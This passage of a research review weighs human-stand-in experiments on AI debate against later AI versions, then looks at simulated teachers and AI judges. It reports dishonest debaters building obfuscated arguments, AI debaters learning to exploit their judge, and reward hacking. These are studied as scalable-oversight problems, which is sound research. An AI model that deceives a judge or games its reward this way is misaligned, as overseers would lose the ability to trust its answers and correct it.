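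Irving and Askell hoped that comparisons would generalize better than absolute results. For example, a finding that one debate format beats another might hold for advanced AI even if a finding that judges reach 90% accuracy does not.

Irving and Askell also conjectured that debate amplifies the judge's existing abilities. A judge who is biased but willing to reconsider would become less biased, while one who welcomes any support for an existing prejudice would reward debaters for supplying it. Debate would then help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it. Majority voting has a threshold of this kind, at 50% accuracy. If 11 people judge independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Irving and Askell had no way to calculate the threshold for debate,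 and they acknowledged that it might differ widely from question to question.

The trials of debate between people were informal. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only their arguments and one pixel revealed by each debater. The honest debater usually won. In another, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and even the layperson who had been in the room misunderstood the question and believed the liar. In a later debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest expert.

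### Physics puzzles and tangled arguments

The Factored Cognition project at Ought, an AI safety organisation, was the human experiment least like a debate between AI systems. Teams of people broke questions into parts and combined the answers, imitating iterated amplification, a related scheme in which people divide hard questions into easier ones and a model learns to give answers consistent with the division. Irving and Askell describe the project as ongoing and give no accuracy figures.

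*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The team reported no overall accuracy, but found that free-form debates didn't work reliably even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

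Dishonest debaters dodged questions and exploited ambiguous phrases. "The displacement of the iceberg", for example, might or might not include the air inside it, and a debater could switch between the two meanings. The team responded by limiting each round to one disputed claim and letting debaters cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent that hadn't seen the rest of the debate. This cross-examination would be easier to run with AI, because developers can copy a program exactly. With people, it required a workaround, such as a teammate who read only the earlier part.

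The new rules didn't prevent a more serious problem, which *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither knows where. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, only the second assertion is false; otherwise, only the first is. The debater can split each assertion again in the same way, until the argument has hundreds of steps and only one is wrong.

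The honest opponent can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 20 at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 2%. A judge who starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and who finds nothing wrong in 20 steps, should now think it

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.98} = 50.5\%$$

likely to be sound. Honest arguments can be just as long, so judges can't simply reject long ones.

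As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the problem also affects later versions of debate that divide a question into smaller ones, and a dishonest debater needs relatively little computation to exploit it.

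### Reading questions with human writers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) at New York University used easier material. They took multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a collection based on long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They paid 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and to pick supporting excerpts. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, with access to the whole story.

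About half of the questions had a wrong answer that was tempting by two separate criteria. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when excerpts were added, and 71.7% when arguments were added too. On the other questions as well, excerpts helped and arguments brought no further gain. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignore them.

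The arguments may have failed because nobody answered them, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added rebuttals. It also kept only the better half of a group of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgement. Accuracy was 74.8% without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and rebuttals, with abstentions included in the total but not counted as correct. The difference wasn't significant. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a small benefit or harm, but a benefit of ten points or more seems unlikely.

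### Student debaters and GPT-4

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection of questions but hid the story from the judge. The debaters had read it and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Of the 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, 12 belonged to the university's debating team and six were researchers on the project.

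The comparison was consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the right answer half of the time and for the wrong one otherwise. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst case of RLHF, where an annotator must rely on one model that may be misleading. They also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts:

| Experts | Judge accuracy with consultancy | Judge accuracy with debate |
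|---|---|---|
| People | 74% (96 sessions) | 84% (154 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 80% (76 sessions) | 78% (87 sessions) |

Debate was significantly better with human experts ($p = 0.04$) but made no detectable difference with GPT-4, a leading model at the time. These two results don't establish that the finding failed to transfer, because the difference between them is much less certain than either result alone. Debate's advantage was 12 points larger with people than with GPT-4, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 28 points, even if every session is treated as independent.

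In the transcripts, GPT-4 was a poor liar, which could explain a real difference. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, while dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. GPT-4 also quoted about a third as much of the story per round of debate as people did, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition.

Consultancy may be too easy to beat, because it forces the expert to be wrong half of the time. The human results imply that judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest consultant and 60% with a dishonest one. If consultants were honest 90% of the time and judges behaved in the same way, accuracy would be

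$$0.9 \times 88\% + 0.1 \times 60\% \approx 85\%,$$

about the same as with debate. An ordinary assistant can help even if it is unreliable. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with a fallible model did substantially better than the model alone or people alone. Debate is more valuable when a model has learned to argue for wrong answers, as reward hacking might teach it to.

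### AI debaters with human judges

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran the experiment with stronger AI debaters (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). They used GPT-4-Turbo, refined its instructions, and had it write 16 versions of each argument. Another model, which couldn't see the story, picked the most persuasive version. The debaters could again show verified quotations from a story that the judges couldn't read.

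Thirty annotators trained as judges, and the researchers kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. In 953 test judgements, these judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. They did significantly better with debate whether or not they could ask questions during the exchange. Being able to ask questions didn't help them, which surprised the researchers.

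Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were, this time with AI judges. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Michael and colleagues had inferred the same pattern by comparing GPT-4 with skilled people, so here human stand-ins did indicate what better AI debaters would do.

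The pattern depends on the format. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people and language models were both more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but that this advantage was smaller for the models. The researchers suggest that the advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. Their persuaders faced no opponent, so the result resembles Khan and colleagues' result for consultants. An experiment with only human persuaders would have overestimated how well people resist a misleading AI.

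### AI judges

In the same study by Khan and colleagues, AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% unaided. Compared with judging unaided, debate raised the accuracy of both AI and human judges by 28 percentage points, though the AI judges remained less accurate than the human ones.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judges with models weaker than the debaters and covered a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer. But when the judge had all the text the debaters had, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone.

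Part of debate's advantage may come from the judge hearing both sides, rather than from the sides answering each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate with double consultancy, in which an AI judge reads a separate case for each answer. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with debate. On easy questions, it was right just over 82% of the time with either double consultancy or debate.

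### Questions on which people already have beliefs

People often already have opinions about the subjects they ask AI about, unlike judges evaluating claims about a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people with existing beliefs judge claims about COVID-19 from AI arguments alone. The judges couldn't open the sources the debaters cited.

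Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the more recent studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people recruited online as judges. Each judge read an exchange about a little-known scientific or technological subject, such as mirror life or supersonic aircraft. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 played the experts in these exchanges. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about their subject.

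Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards ($p = 0.028$), while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. This is weaker evidence for debate than it appears, because the debate group began below 50% and its accuracy would have risen by nearly nine points if the debate had only confused everyone into guessing. The percentages are consistent with about 92 people in this group, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68% for their final accuracy. That interval includes 50%, so the result alone can't rule out guessing.

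A larger pool, which included people who later discussed the debates in groups, reached 61.3% accuracy after reading, a result that is harder to attribute to chance. When people in this pool were at least 75% confident, 74% of their judgements were correct. Combining several people's votes and giving confident people more weight raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people talk after the debate did not raise accuracy. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them, so some of the "right" answers might be disputable.

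### Why the results differ

The studies changed several things at once, which makes it difficult to isolate the cause of any difference:

| Debaters | Judges | What judges could read | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers, one turn (Parrish and colleagues) | 194 crowd workers | The whole story for 90 seconds, and excerpts | 73.3% | – | 71.7% |
| Human writers, two turns (Parrish and colleagues) | 16 selected freelancers | The whole story for five minutes, and excerpts | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
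| Students and researchers (Michael and colleagues) | The same pool of 19 | Quotations only | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | The same pool of 19 | Quotations only | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 21 trained annotators | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Carro and colleagues) | The general public | Arguments only | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

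The most important difference is probably whether judges could see the story. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search it themselves, so the arguments could add little, while judges who couldn't see it depended on the debaters for information. Access to information doesn't explain everything, though, because human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than human debaters did, and their judges still did worse. Judges also seem to benefit from an opponent who can expose misleading quotations.

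Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. For other work, developers would need an equivalent to these quotations, such as experimental data in physics or a program that both debaters can run.

Debater skill is a good explanation for the contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, though the judges and the rules also changed. Time limits look less important. Giving judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference in a pilot by Parrish and colleagues, and OpenAI's physics debates failed although the judges took an hour.

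The kind of question matters. A well-chosen quotation can settle what a character in a story intended, but a physics puzzle may need a chain of reasoning in which any step could be wrong. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate works better for supplying missing information than for changing somebody's mind.

The researchers also had different standards of success. Barnes and colleagues wanted more than 90% accuracy and a clear, systematic advantage for honesty. Khan and colleagues presented their 88% accuracy as encouraging, but even that would have been a failure by Barnes and colleagues' standard.

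### Evidence for a threshold

The results for AI judges give some support to the conjecture about a threshold. Khan and colleagues found that stronger judges were more accurate at every level of debater skill. In Carro and colleagues' study, reading debates lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%, but raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%.

Other results don't fit a single threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable judge than Gemma, fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance ($p = 0.068$). Carro and colleagues summarise 2024 results from Kenton and colleagues in which debate without hidden text could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, and also when judge and debater were the same model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weak AI judges used debate to assign rewards,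 and it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate may therefore help only judges that are capable enough to follow the arguments but not so capable that they don't need them.

People complicate this account because they seemed to benefit even though they probably lagged furthest behind Claude Opus 4.5 in knowledge. Knowing the answer and recognising a bad argument may be separate abilities, and a model that has practised answering questions directly may have little practice in judging debates.

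Irving and Askell's conjecture concerns debaters who have become as convincing as possible, and none of these experiments tests exactly that. Selecting the best of 16 arguments is a small step in that direction. Full training applies much more pressure, and Carro and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 that used it. In one, training through debate with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

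### Whether human debaters predicted AI debaters

This series is one of the few cases in which researchers tried a method with people in the AI's role and later with AI. It tests Irving and Askell's fourth premise fairly directly, at least for debate.

The human experiments were most useful for finding out what can happen. Barnes and Christiano's debaters found a dishonest strategy that nobody knew how to counter, and its logic doesn't depend on whether the debater is a person or an AI. It is less clear that training would lead AI debaters to this strategy. But some AI debaters learned to exploit their judge, which shows that training can produce a dishonest strategy, so it is worth looking for tangled arguments too.

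Claims about direction have a mixed record. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters were human, did not when they were GPT-4, and did again when they were GPT-4-Turbo. Anyone who tested the transfer only in 2023 would have concluded that it failed. Carro and colleagues also found no advantage over consultancy when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, so the ranking can change with the judge as well as the debater. This counts against Irving and Askell's hope that comparisons between formats would be especially stable. The more specific prediction, that skill helps debate and harms consultancy, did better, perhaps because Michael and colleagues based it on why judges made mistakes. In 46% of the wrong judgements in human debates, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, which a better debater would presumably find. In 52% of the wrong judgements in consultancies, the judge had failed to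 get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which would be harder with a better liar.

Debate's advantage over consultancy was 10 points with both human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo, but the match is probably a coincidence. Given its margin of error, the human result could be anywhere from about 0 to 20 points, and the advantage in Khan and colleagues' study was 22 points when the judges were AI models. There is also no figure from real use to compare these results with. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no known documented case of a frontier developer using debate or a similar method in production.

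## Simulated teachers and AI judges in place of people

The debate experiments used people in place of AI, but it is much more common to use a program in place of people, because a program can answer thousands of questions quickly and cheaply. Many papers on interactive learning test their methods on a programmed teacher, and developers of frontier models now get much of their feedback from other models. Each of these substitutions changes what a result is evidence for.

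### Programmed teachers that make mistakes

The simplest programmed teacher has access to the true score of a task and always prefers the clip with the higher total. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, thought this unrealistic and added five teachers, each imperfect in one way. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mostly when the clips' totals are close. A third calls nearly equal clips a tie, and a fourth gives no answer when both clips are bad. The fifth is short-sighted and gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the first step of a 50-step clip counts for less than 1% as much as the last.

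Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on four simulated robot tasks. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method, and PEBBLE adds a period of free exploration and reuses old experience. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, and they don't report that changing the simulated teacher reversed this ranking.

Surprisingly, the teachers that declared ties or skipped questions were more useful than the perfect one on Quadruped, a walking task and one of the harder ones. A perfect teacher has to pick a winner even between two nearly identical clips, which may teach the reward model a distinction that hardly matters. Both methods often did poorly with the two teachers that gave wrong answers. Lee and colleagues tried Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers on one task, but it barely helped.

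These results show how two algorithms respond to particular errors, but not how often people make those errors or whether they make different ones. For example, all six simulated teachers judge a clip by the reward inside it, whereas the people who judged delivery-van clips came closer to judging by regret. The choice of simulated teacher can also determine which method performs better, as it did for COACH and TAMER in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulations. Later work such as *RIME* (2024) reuses B-Pref's teachers, so a method could do well in several papers because it suits the same six programs.

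### Simulated annotators for a language model

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, checked a simulation against people directly. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on comparisons from simulated annotators, which were OpenAI language models with various instructions. They then trained some of the same methods on comparisons from 16 crowd workers. Simulated annotators judged the first set of models and people judged the second. The scores are the percentage of answers preferred to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model:

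| Method | Simulated annotators | People |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation, as in InstructGPT | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Picking the best of 1,024 answers with a reward model | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration (imitating such picks) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Imitating the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Starting model, with no feedback | 36.7 | 44.3 |

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, but that figure includes models such as GPT-4 that the team hadn't trained. Without those models, the correlation was 0.94, based on six models, with one neighbouring pair swapped between the rankings. Only four of the six had learned from comparisons, and both rankings put those four in the same order. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, so an exact match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This is encouraging evidence for claims about how methods rank, but it comes from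 very few methods, one base model and fairly simple requests.

The sizes of the gains matched less well. The best method improved on the starting model by 10 or 11 points with both simulated and human judges. But imitating preferred answers made almost no difference in the simulation, while people rated the resulting model six points below the starting model.

Even the ranking of methods depended on making the simulated annotators as inconsistent as people. Dubois and colleagues used 13 of them and, during training, reversed a quarter of their choices at random. With this noise, as with human feedback, approval rose at first and then fell as the models exploited errors in the reward model. A single GPT-4 judge agreed with people on individual answers about as often as people agreed with one another, but its feedback still gave the wrong ranking of methods. Approval did not fall, and picking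 the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than proximal policy optimisation, which contradicts the human results.

The realistic simulation, with its noisy annotators, also produced a model that people liked less. People preferred its answers 43% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on GPT-4's more consistent choices and 55% for one trained on human choices. Developers therefore need one substitute for human annotators when choosing a training method and a different one when training a model.

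### Language models as experimental participants

Researchers also use language models in place of the volunteers in psychology experiments. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reported a wider gap, reproducing 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions. Researchers need to know the interactions to predict how an effect will change with a new group of people.

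The figures for main effects are higher than the replication rate in the SCORE programme, where 49% of papers replicated with new human participants. The comparison is rough because the studies differ, but it should make us suspicious of the higher figures. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, warn that a model may reproduce a published result because it has memorised it.

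The models also found effects where people had shown none. When the original study reported no significant effect, they produced a significant one 68% to 83% of the time. Suppose a team uses simulated participants to screen hypotheses, half of which are true, and the models confirm 77% of the true ones and 75% of the false ones. The chance that a confirmed hypothesis is true is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.77}{0.5 \times 0.77 + 0.5 \times 0.75} \approx 51\%,$$

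so the screening has told them almost nothing. This is somewhat too harsh, since some of the original studies probably missed real effects. But the simulated effects were also two to three times as large as the human ones, which makes them a poor guide to size.

Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, tested a more practical use. They used data from four studies in which a program chose how to encourage people, for instance when to add a message from a human coach for someone preparing to quit smoking. They asked five open models to imagine a user in a given state and predict how much effort the user would make next. Programs trained on these predictions did better than simple baselines but worse than programs trained on the real data. Human raters given the same descriptions predicted about as well as the models, so much of the shortfall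 may come from guessing at behaviour instead of observing it. The five models had at most 70 billion parameters, and a frontier model might do better.

A failure in Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, matters more for anyone designing work for annotators. They had 162 people do one of three computer tasks in three versions: a plain one, one that was more complex, and one that was badly presented. The participants rated their workload on six scales, for a total of up to 600. Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to act as a human user, did the same tasks and gave its own ratings:

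| Task | People: plain / complex / badly presented | Simulated users: plain / complex / badly presented |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an email | 288 / 318 / 308 | 57 / 92 / 112 |
| Shopping on a website | 122 / 158 / 201 | 119 / 185 / 150 |
| Solving a mystery with a chatbot | 277 / 345 / 314 | 102 / 138 / 133 |

Both people and simulated users rated the plain version easiest in every task. On the shopping site, however, people found bad presentation harder than complexity, while simulated users found complexity harder. Simulated users also reversed people's order in the email task, but there the difference between people's two ratings wasn't significant. Kuo and colleagues got the same reversal with Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5, though they checked only the email task.

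A company could use such a simulation to find out whether a new feature makes its annotation screen more tiring, but using one to choose between two new features would be unwise. The simulated ratings correlated well with people's overall, so a high correlation does not protect against choosing the wrong feature.

Simulated participants also tend to be more alike than real ones. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to repeat an experiment in which groups agree on a rule for distributing income. The AI groups favoured the same rule as human groups, but far more uniformly, and their judgements changed with the model and the language of the persona description.

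### What AI judges favour

In AlpacaFarm, the simulated annotators matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, nearly as often as a fourth person did (66%). Part of this agreement may come from a shared bias, since both the crowd workers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers. Using a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers raised the average length from the starting model's 278 characters to 570. If people and AI judges both overrate length, comparing their judgments won't reveal the bias.

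AI judges may also favour work that resembles their own. The simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm scored GPT-4 and ChatGPT about nine points higher than people did. They scored Davinci001, an older OpenAI model, eight points lower than people did, so a general preference for OpenAI's models can't explain the pattern.

An AI judge's bias toward work that resembles its own output would do most harm where people still do better work than models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how the research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. None of the six models described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. On such tasks, a biased judge could mark down a better human version. Training a model against the judge's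 scores would then make the model more like the judge, and the scores would keep rising.

### A model in place of the expert

In sandwiching, researchers study how to supervise capable models by having people supervise a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts who can check the result. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) adapts this idea, replacing the human expert with a version of Claude Opus. A smaller model writes short stories or plans for AI safety experiments, and a second copy of it acts as the reward model. Opus writes detailed reviews of a sample of the work, and the reward model learns to imitate them.

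Training directly on Opus's scores gave the largest improvement. Imitating its reviews gave Claude Haiku 4.5 all of that improvement on the research plans with a tenth as many reviews. For Qwen3-8B, which wrote the stories, it gave about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer reviews. The written comments were important because a reward model trained only on Opus's numerical scores soon gave high marks to stories that Opus rated worse.

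Opus defines quality in this experiment, so recovering all of the improvement means meeting Opus's standards. Human readers might not like the stories more. Ye and Benton call using Opus in place of people a simplification, and it probably makes the task easier in some ways, because Opus doesn't get tired and is from the same family as Haiku. Without any reviews, Haiku's own grading achieved 39% of the possible improvement, compared with 8% for Qwen's. Similar preferences between Haiku and Opus could be one reason, though the tasks and the models' abilities also differed.

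Collecting the feedback from people would also be slow. The lighter version of the Haiku experiment began with 3,000 reviews, which would take 1,000 hours if a human expert needed 20 minutes for each. The result supports the claim that an algorithm can get more out of scarce expert feedback when that feedback includes detailed comments. The method has yet to be tested with experts who disagree, skim or change their minds.

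### Whether findings about people still matter

If models provide most of the feedback, some findings about human teachers become irrelevant. Findings about how people give live feedback stop mattering when nobody gives any. For example, an AI judge doesn't wait two seconds for the pins to fall in a bowling game. A fixed judge with fixed instructions also doesn't become stricter over the years.

The opposing argument is that people have moved to positions where each judgement has more influence. They write the rubrics, and developers use their verdicts to decide whether an AI judge can be trusted. Hullman and colleagues make a related case about simulated participants. Showing that a model resembled people in one study can't rule out bias in the next, they argue, whereas statistical calibration can correct the bias if researchers collect some human data and its assumptions hold. In its simplest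 form, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i - \hat f(X_i)\right],$$

where $\hat f$ is the model's verdict, $N$ is the number of cases that only the model judged, and $Y_i$ is the human verdict on each of $n$ cases that both judged.

Suppose an AI judge approves 70% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 more, it approves 71% and people approve 62%. Subtracting this 9-point gap gives a corrected approval rate of $70 - 9 = 61\%$. If the judge and the people disagree on a quarter of the 200, the margin of error is about seven points either way, no better than with the 200 human verdicts alone. If they disagree on a tenth, it falls to about four points. In both cases, the correction doesn't remove mistakes that people consistently make.

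Human errors can also lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose people pick the better of two answers 70% of the time. A judge that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, will agree with them on

$$0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 68\%$$

of pairs. A judge that copies 90% of their choices, right or wrong, is itself right only $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$ of the time. A developer who selects for agreement will pick the second judge. Findings about when people misjudge answers, such as Wen and colleagues' evaluators who approved persuasive mistakes, therefore matter at least as much when people only validate the judge.

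The second position is stronger for findings about judgement, but it doesn't make the whole literature applicable. Volunteers in toy experiments mostly reacted to behaviour they had just seen, whereas someone writing a rubric has to anticipate behaviour. Ho and colleagues' dog trainers didn't foresee how a reward-maximising learner would use their rewards. Rubric authors might make the same mistake, although they have more time to think and can test a draft on a model first. It would take an experiment with rubric authors to find out.
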